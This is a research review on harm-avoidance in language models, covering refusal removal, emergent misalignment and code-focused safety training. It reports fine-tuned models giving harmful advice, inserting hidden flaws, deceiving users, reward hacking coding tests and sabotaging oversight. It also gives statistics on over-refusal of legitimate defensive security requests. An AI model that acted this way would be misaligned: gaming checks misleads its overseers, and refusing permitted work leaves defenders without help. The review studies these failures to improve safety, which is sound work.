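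If the employee who wants a forged doctor's note asks whether forgery is acceptable, the model has to give a verdict, but it can write the note or refuse to without reaching one. Once its refusals are removed, the model can still answer a moral question correctly, but that answer may not affect how it handles a request.

Even before its refusals were removed, whether OLMo-3 understood the moral content of a borderline request made almost no difference to whether it complied. The probability of compliance was 0.77 when it had understood and 0.73 when it had not. Many borderline requests deserve an answer, so a high compliance rate isn't a failure in itself. After its refusals were removed, OLMo-3 complied with all the borderline requests.

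The order in which a model acquires the two abilities may help explain this. Reblitz-Richardson tracked OLMo-3's internal representation of moral content through 25 of the training checkpoints that Ai2 publishes. By the end of pretraining, its cosine with the fully trained version was 0.999. Instruction tuning rotated it by about 40 degrees, and later training did not rotate it further. The refusal direction had a cosine of only 0.155 with its nearest counterpart in the pretrained model. Moral understanding in OLMo-3 seems to come from pretraining text, whereas refusal is mostly added later, so removing refusal need not disturb moral understanding.

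Another experiment examined what refusal responds to. Reblitz-Richardson took 42 pairs of closely matched requests, one harmful and one harmless, and copied parts of OLMo-3's internal state from one member of a pair to the other. The measure was the share of the full effect that a partial copy reproduced:

R(k) = effect of copying k moral components / effect of copying everything

| Moral components copied | Effect on the judgement signal | Effect on the refusal signal |
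|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

The judgement signal kept responding as more moral content was copied, but the refusal signal levelled off at about a quarter of the full effect. Copying the harm direction alone reproduced 0.33 of the effect on refusal, at least as much as copying all sixteen moral components. Refusal in OLMo-3 therefore appears to depend on a fairly narrow cue that something is harmful, and much less on the wider content the model uses to judge.

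The curves are suggestive, but the experiment was small. When Reblitz-Richardson tested the difference between the two signals directly, the confidence interval included zero (−0.07 to 0.39). Reblitz-Richardson estimates that settling the question would take about 140 pairs. The effects are also changes in internal signals, and OLMo-3 rarely refused this kind of request in practice.

Llama 3.1 was different. Copying moral content at a comparable depth in the network reproduced 85% of the effect on refusal and 79% of the effect on judgement, so its refusals and judgements seem to depend on much the same content. This would explain why removing refusals damaged its judgement. Qwen2.5 fell somewhere in between, but the sample was too small to place it more exactly.

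Llama also shows that two decisions can have nearly perpendicular directions and still depend on the same information. The directions for its refusal decision and its moral verdict had a cosine of 0.08, compared with 0.10 in OLMo-3. By that measure, the two decisions should have been at least as independent in Llama as in OLMo-3, but only Llama's moral judgement got worse.

Llama kept about half of its refusals, which fits the idea that a model is safer if it draws on its moral understanding when it refuses. But it also lost more of its judgement than the other two models. The three models differ in size, training data and developer, so comparing them can't establish whether the two results are connected.

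### Refusals of other kinds of harm

In *Not All Refusals Are Equal*, Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin (2026) studied 24 open-weight models and found that the loss of refusals sometimes stayed largely within cybersecurity but often spread to other categories. The pattern was weaker on a second test set. The researchers also have an interest in the result, because their company, Cracken AI, wants models with cybersecurity refusals removed for its own offensive security work.

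Work on internal signals suggests that removing refusals for one category of risk would also weaken them somewhat for others. Zhao and colleagues found that harm directions vary across categories, whereas refusal directions are more consistent. A model may therefore recognise fraud and violence in different ways but refuse both through largely the same mechanism, so damaging that mechanism would affect both.

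How developers build safety training also seems to matter. Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025), in *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, applied one form of refusal removal to ten general models and gave each model 50 harmful and 50 harmless requests before and after. Six were versions of one 1.7-billion-parameter model with different pretraining data. The version that kept its refusals best combined filtering out unsafe text, rewriting unsafe passages as educational ones, labelling harmful content, and adding examples of refusal. A version with only the filtering and rewriting refused harmful requests most often before the removal, but lost many of those refusals afterwards.

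None of the six versions of the model that Agnihotri and colleagues tested had refusal examples without other safety data, so the experiment can't show that training on refusals alone is the most fragile approach, as they conclude. It supports the narrower claim that combining several kinds of safety data made refusals harder to remove from this small model. The version that added refusal examples to filtered and rewritten text held up better than the one without them.

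The team also had models label whether their own answers were refusals. The labels were unreliable, and they disagreed more with an outside judge's after refusals were removed. A model's labels are therefore poor evidence of whether it still refuses.

### Willingness and ability in coding models

For coding models, the main evidence comes from *Willing but Unable*, whose three models belong to Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder family. The researchers gave each model safe Python code, consisting of 20 web applications and 50 short snippets, and asked it to insert the database flaw. The unmodified models refused at these rates:

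| Model size | Longer web applications | Short snippets |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters | 100% | 100% |
| 7 billion | 73.3% | 4.7% |
| 3 billion | 0% | 6.7% |

The 7-billion-parameter model is the odd case because it refused nearly three-quarters of the time on one collection and hardly ever on the other, even though the flaw and the instruction were the same for both. The researchers suggest that longer programs look more like the harmful examples in its safety training. In RMCBench, however, models refused less often as inputs grew longer, and the two collections also differ in other ways, such as the database software they use.

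A refusal rate does not show how much harmful code a model would produce, because a model that tries can still fail. The two parts multiply:

H = (1 − R) × S

The share of requests that end in the harmful result, H, is 1 minus the refusal rate, R, multiplied by the share of attempts that succeed, S, or H = (1 − R) × S. On the longer applications, the unmodified 7-billion-parameter model refused 73.3% of requests and succeeded in about 81% of its attempts, so about 22% of requests (0.267 × 0.81) ended in the harmful result. The 3-billion-parameter model refused nothing and succeeded about 32% of the time. The totals are only ten points apart, but refusals were the main reason the larger model's was low, while the smaller model usually failed at what it attempted.

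After refusals were removed, all three models attempted almost every task, but success still depended on model size. The smallest model succeeded less than half the time, while the two larger ones succeeded about 90% of the time.

A model that fails at a harmful task because it lacks the skill is not avoiding harm. Its failure protects people only until someone switches to a better model, whereas a model can refuse however skilled it is.

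It is not always easy to tell from a model's output whether it was unwilling or unable to do what was asked. When the 3-billion-parameter model failed, it often returned the safe code unchanged with a comment acknowledging the request, or it edited the wrong part of the program. The researchers attributed both to a lack of skill. But returning the code unchanged could also be an unstated refusal, and their automatic check looked only for typical refusal phrases. They read 100 replies by hand and found three refusals that the check had missed.

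Refusing was not always the right response in this study. The researchers wanted flawed code to train tools that find such flaws, and the 14-billion-parameter model refused every request, which would have blocked this defensive project. The results also come from one model family. In pilot tests, unmodified DeepSeek-Coder models did not refuse the same requests, even though a DeepSeek-Coder model had one of the highest refusal rates in RMCBench.

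*Willing but Unable* tested only one type of flaw in one programming language. It cannot show whether the altered models would still have refused to help with fraud or weapons. It also cannot show whether they would have recognised a request to insert a flaw as harmful, or said that inserting one was wrong. A search in December 2026 found no published study that had removed a coding model's refusals and then tested any of this.

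The results from general models may not carry over to coding models. Judgement held up in two of the three general models that Reblitz-Richardson tested and fell in the other. A coding model built on any of them would have had a lot of further training, which might have changed how its refusals and verdicts are connected. The moral scenarios also concern everyday conduct, such as helping a stranger or returning money. A model could judge those correctly and still judge inconsistently whether it is wrong to write a program that records a stranger's typing.

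A study to fill this gap would test one coding model before and after its refusals are removed, using three sets of questions: requests to label as harmful or harmless, moral scenarios that include software, and harmful requests from outside computing. It would need several hundred scenarios to detect a moderate loss of judgement. It would also need at least one other model family, since testing only Llama would have given a very different picture from testing only OLMo-3. The study would still not cover harm that a model does unasked. The closest evidence on that comes from comparing models trained on insecure code with models trained to comply.

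## When narrow training changes behaviour elsewhere

Some training leaves most of a model's refusals in place but makes it give harmful answers to harmless questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, meaning broad harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow task. It concerns the fourth part of harm-avoidance, not doing harm unasked. The first well-known case came from models trained to write flawed code.

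### The insecure-code experiment

Jan Betley and colleagues reported the effect in February 2025, and *Nature* published a version of their paper in January 2026. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and an open-weight coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, on 6,000 coding examples. In each example, a user asked for simple Python code and received an answer with an undisclosed security flaw. In the talk *Emergent Misalignment*, co-author Evans described these answers as malicious because a novice might use the code.

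*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two control sets that the team also made. The secure set paired the same requests with secure code. The educational set kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that users explicitly asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching.

After training, the researchers asked each model eight open-ended questions unrelated to programming, such as how to make money quickly or what to do when bored. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and, separately, for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. Most later studies use the same scheme.

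GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time after the insecure-code training and never before it, according to *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*, The Decoder's news article on the study. Some answers praised dictators, and others recommended fraud or large quantities of sleeping pills. Models trained on only 500 different examples gave few such answers, and models trained on either of the two control sets gave none.

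The answers in the educational control contained the same flaws, so learning to write insecure code was not enough to change the model's conduct. The difference was whether writing the code betrayed the person who asked for it. Betraying a user in code and giving harmful advice about everyday life must therefore have something in common inside the model, which is evidence that at least part of harm-avoidance is a single disposition.

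### Comparison with a model trained to comply

Betley and colleagues suspected that they had simply broken the insecure-code model's safety training, so they compared that model with a version of GPT-4o that they had trained to accept harmful requests. Evans reports that the insecure-code model still refused most harmful requests, while the compliant model showed essentially no misalignment on the eight innocent questions. The insecure-code model refused harmful requests much more often than the compliant one, but did worse on tests of deception and truthfulness.

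The insecure-code model would have looked safer than the jailbroken model on a refusal test, but more dangerous on the eight questions used to test for emergent misalignment. In *"Emergent misalignment" vs "Jailbroken models"*, yongzx points out that refusal tests use harmful requests and emergent misalignment tests mostly use innocent ones, so each can miss what the other detects. The comparison shows that a model can lose refusals without a broad change in conduct, and can also change broadly while keeping most of its refusals.

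The comparison is weaker because the insecure-code set contained only harmful examples, while the compliant model's training data diluted them with harmless ones. Dubiński and colleagues later found that dilution alone can prevent the eight questions from revealing emergent misalignment. Some of the compliant model's good behaviour might therefore come from the mixture rather than the kind of harm it learned.

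OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) tested a "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse. The model gave misaligned answers to 7% of a set of 44 questions, under a stricter definition of misalignment than Betley's. These answers fell in a few narrow areas, including suggestions of suicide to vulnerable users. The absence of refusals did not make the model generally malicious, but the suicide suggestions clearly show that it had not kept all of its harm-avoidance.

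Refusals also gave little protection against emergent misalignment. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned safety-trained and helpful-only versions of GPT-4o on bad advice about subjects like health, law and car maintenance, the two became about equally misaligned. But when the researchers used reinforcement learning on o3-mini, a reasoning model, the helpful-only version became substantially more misaligned than the safety-trained one. Safety training may therefore help more when a model learns from its own attempts than when it imitates examples.

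In a newer experiment, *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) used reinforcement learning to reward gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, for answering harmful requests that came in one particular form. Its rate of harmful answers to new requests in that form rose from 8% to 82%, but barely changed for the same requests in plain form.

Broad misalignment stayed near zero, but the model became more likely to take harmful actions in simulated agentic work, so its behaviour changed somewhat beyond the requests it had learned to accept. Chat questions alone are therefore not enough to conclude that losing refusals leaves everything else intact.

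Khursheed and colleagues also gave some copies of the model character training first, teaching them a written set of rules that included avoiding harm. These copies learned to comply more slowly but eventually gave harmful answers about as often as those without character training. Before 92% of their harmful answers, they reasoned that the rules did not apply, compared with 34% for the model without character training. They evidently still knew the rules after they had stopped following them.

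### Two explanations: a harmful character and lost alignment

Evans explains this in terms of the assistant's character. An honest assistant would rarely slip a flaw into someone's code, but a malicious one might do so often. Training can therefore make the flawed answers more likely by making the assistant slightly more malicious. Making it malicious only in coding conversations would work just as well, but no training examples reward good behaviour elsewhere, so nothing stops the change from spreading.

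An idealised calculation shows how small pieces of evidence could add up. Suppose that training treated every answer as evidence about the assistant who wrote it:

odds of malice after training = odds before × rⁿ

Here n is the number of different examples, and r is how many times more likely a malicious assistant is than an honest one to give each answer. If r is only 1.002, 500 examples multiply the odds that the assistant is malicious by about 2.7, while 6,000 multiply them by about 160,000. An honest assistant would also give the answers in the educational set, so there r is even closer to 1 and the odds hardly change. Real training does not calculate these odds, and the value of r is invented, but the formula matches the weak effect of 500 examples and the result of the educational control.

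Wang and colleagues looked for such a character inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal state into a large number of separate features, of which only a few are active at a time. Theirs had 2.1 million. They did the following:

1. They recorded how active each feature was before and after training on bad advice, and picked the 1,000 features whose activity had increased most.
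2. They artificially strengthened each of these in the original model to see whether it caused misalignment.
3. They weakened the most effective ones in the misaligned models to see whether behaviour improved.

The strongest feature responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text, and Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the retrained models. Its activity distinguished the misaligned models from the others without error. On this account, GPT-4o learned to portray such characters during pretraining, and narrow training on bad answers led it to act like one.

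In *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, Giordani (2025) argues that training on insecure code erodes earlier alignment and lets the pretrained model's behaviour return. Giordani compared three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B: the pretrained model, the instruction-tuned model, and the instruction-tuned model after training on insecure code. Each was tested for the probability it assigned to a harmful answer about what it would wish for. The instruction-tuned model assigned that answer a low probability, while the other two assigned it similar, much higher ones.

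Giordani then compared the gradients from the insecure and educational sets, which have identical answers. Gradients from the same set tended to point in similar directions, while those from different sets were often perpendicular or opposed. The model was responding to the code's purpose as well as the code itself. But Giordani had subtracted an average from the gradients before comparing them. If that average covered both sets, the subtraction would make any consistent difference look like opposition. The result also fits the character explanation, which predicts that the user's purpose should matter.

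Erosion alone cannot explain emergent misalignment. Evans reports that pretrained models, which have little alignment to lose, also become misaligned after insecure-code training, and show more misalignment than instruction-tuned models when both are asked questions in a code-like format. The result for the helpful-only GPT-4o also supports this conclusion. Harmless fine-tuning can erode refusals, yet the secure-code control gave none of the malicious answers.

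Later work suggests that misaligned models have weaker protective features as well as a stronger harmful character. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reported that many of the features whose activity fell most in misaligned models concerned giving advice or answering questions. Restoring the feature that had fallen most brought misalignment below 1% in every misaligned model tested. However, weakening these features in the original model often did little to make it malicious. The features seem to restrain harmful behaviour, but losing that restraint does not by itself give a model a motive for harm.

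In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues found the same rise and fall in four open-weight models. Strengthening a single feature could produce misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They searched a collection of pretraining text for the source of these features and retrieved recurring stories about villains and domination.

If one feature can affect advice on health, money and politics at once, these behaviours share some internal mechanism. Refusal seems to depend less on that mechanism, since the insecure-code model kept most of its refusals. This is consistent with the evidence that models represent harm and refusal separately.

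### Low rates and incoherent answers

Critics object that the effect is sometimes too small to interpret. *Position* (2026), a critique by Vansh Gupta and colleagues, describes models trained on odd but harmless material, either unusual aesthetic preferences or toilet humour. On the eight questions, 54 of 918 coherent answers (5.88%) were misaligned after training on aesthetic preferences, and 47 of 1,039 (4.52%) after training on toilet humour. Another team had reported 4.01% for insecure code. A rate of a few per cent is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned malice, because training on odd but harmless material can produce a rate as high.

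*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that models trained on narrow medical, financial and sports data gave misaligned answers 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time, respectively. Each rate comes from 1,344 answers to 168 questions outside the training subjects. Insecure code appears to be a relatively weak cause of misalignment. Wang and colleagues also found that it produced less than bad advice did, partly because their models often replied to ordinary questions with code.

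A damaged model might also produce nonsense that a judge mistakes for misalignment. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports misalignment in models that remained fluent. Llama 1B gave misaligned answers up to 9% of the time, while 95% of its answers were coherent. Fine-tuning all the weights of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, instead of training a small add-on, raised its rate of misaligned answers to as much as 36%, so the use of add-ons does not explain the effect.

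Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tested these objections most broadly, in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They trained eight open-weight models on each of 13 datasets and measured eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They left out test questions on the same subject as the training data. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained a control model on good answers to the same requests, and the controls showed almost no change.

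The behaviours had different starting rates, so the researchers expressed each increase as a share of the room left for it to grow:

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

Here r is the rate of bad answers before training and r′ is the rate afterwards. If r is 0.60 and r′ is 0.77, then Δ is 0.17/0.40, or 0.425. The table gives averages over all the datasets, with changes in refusals and coherence in percentage points.

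| Model | Average Δ | Δ for deception | Change in refusals | Change in coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | −6.3 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | −4.1 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | −2.8 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | +2.5 | −14.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | +3.8 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | −1.6 | −12.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | +0.9 | −0.9 |
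| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.0 | −0.1 |

The critics are partly right about coherence, which fell in every model. Ministral also lost 6.67 points on tests of general ability, so damage to the model may explain some of its large shift in behaviour. But Qwen3-8B lost the most coherence and its behaviour changed only moderately, while Gemma-4-31B stayed coherent and still became more deceptive. The training had almost no effect on Qwen3.8-27B, possibly because the add-on reached less of that model's unusual architecture. Each combination of model and dataset had only one training run, so chance may explain some of the smaller differences.

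Average refusal rates changed by at most 6.3 points, and they rose in three models whose conduct got worse. Changes on particular datasets could be larger than these averages. Even so, the results show, as Betley found in far fewer models, that refusals are a poor guide to how much the rest of a model's conduct has changed.

Low scores on the eight questions can also be misleading. Models trained on the insecure-code dataset scored an average of 0.00 on them, yet discrimination shifted by an average of 0.18. Across all 104 trained models, the eight-question score correlated closely with the average shift (rank correlation 0.84), but it left 40.5% of the variation between behaviours unexplained. Two models with identical scores typically differed by 0.28 on the behaviour where they differed most.

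These figures are the most direct evidence on whether harm-avoidance is one disposition or several. The strong correlation suggests that a general component moves many behaviours together. The differences within pairs show that a model can still change a lot on one behaviour, such as deception or discrimination, and little on another.

### Good answers in chat, bad answers in code-like settings

Evans found that models became more misaligned when the researchers asked their questions in a format resembling the coding examples. Dubiński and colleagues argue that this reflects a real property of the models rather than an unreliable measurement. They call it conditional misalignment, meaning that models behave well in standard tests but harmfully when something resembles the training data.

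They mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations in various proportions, then asked the eight questions with and without an instruction to format the answer like code:

| Model | Insecure code in the mix | Misaligned, standard questions | Misaligned, code-like format |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
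| GPT-4.1 | 90% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

A developer who ran only the standard test on GPT-4o would have found almost nothing wrong, even when 90% of the training data was insecure code. In the educational control, giving the insecure code a legitimate purpose reduced misalignment but did not always eliminate it. When questions were framed like the control's training requests, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, compared with 0.3% for GPT-4o.

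Corrective training works better when it comes after the narrow training. Dubiński and colleagues trained the misaligned GPT-4o on 10,000 helpful conversations, and misalignment in the code-like format fell to 0.41%, which was still about ten times the rate on standard questions. That rate is low, but nearly all of a coding model's tasks would use code-like formats, so the standard questions are a particularly poor test for it.

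### Reward hacking in coding environments

Reward hacking means earning a reward in a way the designers did not intend, such as making a program's tests pass without solving the problem. In November 2025, Anthropic published a study by MacDiarmid and colleagues of models that learned to do this during the kind of reinforcement learning Anthropic uses for its own products. Learning to cheat in coding environments made the models misaligned more broadly, even though nobody had trained them on malicious answers.

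Anthropic then gave a misaligned model further safety training in the style of ordinary chat. The model behaved well in chat-like tests but continued to misbehave in agentic ones. Dubiński and colleagues cite this as an earlier case of conditional misalignment. For coding agents, it is the most worrying of these results, because developers usually rely on chat training to fix misalignment and on chat tests to check for it. It also suggests that a model can be disposed to avoid causing harm unasked in conversation but lack that disposition when it edits files and runs commands.

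Anthropic substantially reduced the problem with inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour acceptable, such as a statement that hacking is allowed. Cheating then no longer implies a dishonest character, much as a teacher's request explains the flawed code in the educational set. This may not remove the problem entirely. Dubiński and colleagues used a similar instruction while training GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions. When they repeated the instruction in later tests, the model gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time if it had been trained on its own outputs, and 21.6% if it had been trained on another model's.

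Other teams have seen narrower effects of reward hacking. An OpenAI model that learned to cheat on real coding problems scored 0% on Wang and colleagues' main test of misalignment, but it became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, and the toxic persona feature became more active. Khursheed and colleagues taught gpt-oss-20b to cheat, and its hacking rate on one set of impossible coding tasks rose from 3% to 38%, while broad misalignment stayed near zero. We can't tell why Anthropic's models changed more, because the models and environments differed too much.

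Khursheed and colleagues found a division similar to the one in Anthropic's study. Models with character training still learned to cheat on coding tasks, but they continued to cheat less than the plain model on short written tasks. They retained the most of what they had learned about honesty in settings unlike the one that rewarded cheating.

### From ordinary text to insecure code

Fine-tuning on text that is not code can also make the programs a model writes less secure, according to *SoK* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025). The paper reviewed 149 papers on the security of AI coding systems and added new experiments. A developer who retrains a coding model to handle customer correspondence, for example, might therefore make its code less secure even if the training data contained no programs.

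This result is weaker evidence for a shared disposition than Betley's, because training on prose could make a model forget safe programming habits without making it less concerned about users. Showing that its programs still work would not rule this out, since Wu and colleagues note that functional correctness can improve while security gets worse. A better test would be to have the retrained model look for security flaws in other people's code. If it could still find them but wrote the same flaws into its own programs, forgetting would be a less likely explanation.

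Wang and colleagues' attempts to repair GPT-4o suggest that the connection between prose and code is partial. They started with the version trained on insecure code, then trained one copy on secure code and another on correct health advice. Little more than a hundred examples reduced misaligned answers to 0.1% in the first copy and 0.5% in the second. But even after further training, the copy trained on health advice was more likely to write insecure code than the copy trained on secure code.

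## Safety training aimed at code, and what it costs

Chat safety training leaves gaps when a model works on code, so some researchers build safety data out of programming tasks. They want the model to refuse requests for malicious code and to write secure code for honest users. This training risks over-refusal, because defenders also study malware and search their own systems for flaws, and a model trained to refuse attackers may refuse defenders too.

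### How PurpCode learns written rules

In *PurpCode*, Liu, Diwan and colleagues (2025) taught a model to reason about security before it answers. The University of Illinois team won the defenders' prize in an Amazon contest where some universities built coding models and others attacked them. They started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a general chat model, and trained it in two stages.

The first stage, rule learning, works as follows:

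1. The model receives a request together with written rules. Some rules explain how to judge what the user wants and how to choose between refusing, helping with the safe part and helping fully. Others list what the model may and may not produce. If the request tends to lead to a particular security flaw, the model also receives a description of that flaw, with good and bad examples.
2. The model writes eight answers, each starting with a safety analysis.
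3. Automatic checks grade the answers. Depending on the task, a code analyser looks for flaws, a set of tests checks that the program works, or another language model judges whether the answer would help an attacker or needlessly refuses a legitimate question.
4. If any of the eight pass, the researchers add one to the training data. They replace the long rules with a short reminder, so the model has to learn to recall the relevant rule for itself.

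Recall matters because there are far too many rules to include with every request. One widely used catalogue lists 943 types of software weakness.

The second stage is reinforcement learning on about 143,000 tasks, with separate checks for safety and usefulness. An answer normally earns a reward of 1 if it passes every check for its task and 0 otherwise. At first, the model learned under this scheme that it could avoid security flaws by writing no code. Liu and colleagues therefore changed the reward for secure-code tasks to 1 for secure code, 0.8 for a refusal and 0 for flawed code.

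The training algorithm then compares answers to the same request:

A = (r − m) / s

An answer's score, A, is its reward minus the mean reward of its group, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive A more likely. Suppose the model answers one request with a secure program that earns 1, a refusal that earns 0.8 and two flawed programs that earn 0. The secure program then has an A of about +1.2, the refusal +0.8 and each flawed program −1.0, so the refusal becomes more likely. If the model later writes three secure programs and one refusal, the refusal's reward is below the mean and it becomes less likely. Training therefore favors refusals while the model is still bad at secure coding, and discourages them as it improves.

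### What PurpCode gained

The table gives the results for the 32-billion-parameter model. Higher is better in every row.

| Test | Before | After rule learning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help with cyberattacks (CyberSecEval) | 98.0% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| Secure code (CodeLMSec) | 29.2% | 71.4% | 94.8% |
| Secure code (CyberSecEval) | 64.8% | 68.5% | 80.8% |
| Code both secure and working (CWEval) | 40.0% | 40.0% | 48.0% |
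| Answers harmless requests that resemble attacks (CyberSecEval) | 84.4% | 62.5% | 92.7% |
| Answers harmless general questions that sound harmful (XSTest) | 95.2% | 93.2% | 98.0% |
| Ordinary programming (HumanEval+) | 83.5% | 81.1% | 83.5% |

Before training, the model already gave safe answers to 98.0% of 1,000 cyberattack tasks, so it had little room to improve on malicious requests. Training reduced the unsafe answers from about 20 to about 8. The large gains were in secure code, and they extended beyond Python, the language the team had focused on. In Java, for example, the share of secure answers rose from 48.5% to 83.0%. Programmers would probably notice a smaller benefit than these figures suggest, because the model's score rose by only eight points on the test that also required the code to work.

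Rule learning alone made the model refuse many more harmless requests that resembled attacks. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded useful answers as well as safe ones, more than reversed this increase. In a 14-billion-parameter version, however, rule learning raised the share of these requests that the model answered from 90.1% to 93.9%.

After both stages, the smaller version's share of safe answers on the cyberattack tasks had dropped from 99.1% to 96.2%, roughly 29 more unsafe answers. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to randomness. The standard error of the difference is about 0.7 percentage points, so the particular choice of tasks is unlikely to explain it. Variation between training runs might explain it, because a run with differently selected training tasks scored 99.2%.

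Liu and colleagues also applied two earlier training methods to the same 14-billion-parameter model. Both methods aim at secure code, and each had a serious side effect:

- SafeCoder raised secure answers on CodeLMSec from 39.6% to 97.9%. But the model then answered only 23.2% of the harmless XSTest questions, down from 86.8%, and its rate of code that was both secure and working fell from 48% to 20%.
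- ProSec improved secure coding without adding over-refusal, but safe answers on the cyberattack tasks fell from 99.1% to 82.5%.

After ProSec training, the model became less likely to give honest users flawed code but more likely to help attackers. Training can evidently improve one part of harm-avoidance while weakening another, which bears directly on whether harm-avoidance is a single disposition.

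PurpCode's 32-billion-parameter model also improved on two general tests of over-refusal, XSTest and PHTest, answering more harmless questions than before. But Liu and colleagues used these tests only to measure over-refusal, so the scores do not show whether the model became better or worse at refusing requests about weapons, fraud or other harms outside computing.

### Training on malicious-code requests

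Members of the same university team worked on refusals more directly. In *MOCHA*, Wahed, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained seven open-weight coding models and two general Llama models on 10,084 examples built around malicious-code requests. They trained a small add-on for each model and left its original weights unchanged.

The table shows refusal rates on MOCHA's own test requests, the average refusal rate on four outside collections, and an average score on ordinary programming problems.

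| Model | MOCHA refusals, before → after | Outside refusals, before → after | Programming, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 0.5B | 8.3% → 30.0% | 59.4% → 63.3% | 50.0 → 46.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 14.3% → 31.0% | 66.6% → 77.0% | 60.0 → 58.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 32.0% → 61.0% | 81.8% → 90.5% | 72.5 → 71.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 34.5% → 53.5% | 83.9% → 88.8% | 76.0 → 74.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 49.0% → 79.8% | 88.2% → 95.3% | 80.1 → 79.3 |
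| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 3.8% → 35.0% | 43.4% → 71.3% | 57.1 → 56.6 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 15.8% → 41.3% | 65.5% → 83.5% | 69.3 → 68.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 22.8% → 45.8% | 55.1% → 83.6% | 47.4 → 46.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.5% → 51.0% | 52.4% → 81.0% | 55.6 → 58.9 |

Every model refused more after training. The models had learned more than a list of forbidden programs, because the improvement extended to a type of malware that the researchers had left out of the training data. On that type, the largest Qwen model's refusal rate rose from 38% to 71%.

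Wahed and colleagues report an increase of up to 32.4% on outside tests. This figure is in percentage points and is their average for a single collection, MaliciousGPT. But the rates they publish for the nine models on that collection give an average gain of about 25 points, which is still large. AdvBench had almost no room for improvement, since the models refused between 94% and 100% of its code requests before training. This is further evidence that AdvBench requests are unusually easy to recognise as harmful.

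Training on safety data made of code can clearly strengthen refusals of malicious code, as the prose-heavy explanation predicts. But the main experiments did not compare it with training on an equal amount of prose safety data, so the benefit might come from extra safety training of any kind. A written instruction to be careful, without any training, usually achieved much less. In the largest Qwen model, it raised the refusal rate on MOCHA from 49.0% to 56.3%.

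Programming scores fell slightly in eight of the nine models, by 0.5 to 3.9 points, and rose in the ninth. But the tests used ordinary programming problems, so a model could do well on them and still refuse a security analyst's requests.

Multi-turn conversations remained a weak point in both projects. Before the MOCHA training, the largest Qwen model refused malicious requests 54 points less often when they were spread over several turns. PurpCode gave safe answers in 87.8% of cases in one multi-turn test, compared with 95.1% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Liu and colleagues suggest this was because their reinforcement learning used only single requests.

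### Defenders turned away

In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues at Scale AI (2026) measured over-refusal using 2,390 real requests from a US student competition in which teams protect live computer systems against professional attackers. All the requests were legitimate, yet the models refused 12.2% of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%.

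Requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" were refused 30.5% of the time, compared with 11.2% for other requests, a ratio of 2.72. The published percentages imply that only about 120 requests contained such words, accounting for about 36 of the 291 refusals, so most of the refused requests contained none of them. Campbell and colleagues describe the two groups as equivalent in meaning, but they sorted real requests by keyword, so the groups may also have differed in what the defenders wanted done.

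The researchers also trained simple classifiers to predict which requests the models would refuse. They scored each classifier by the chance that it would rank a refused request above an answered one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. A classifier that used only keywords and claims of permission scored 0.572, while one that used a numerical representation of the whole request scored 0.827. The models seem to have reacted much more to a request's general resemblance to harmful ones than to single words.

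Refusal rates also depended on the task, which is a separate finding from the one about keywords:

| Defensive task | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| System hardening (closing weaknesses before an attack) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

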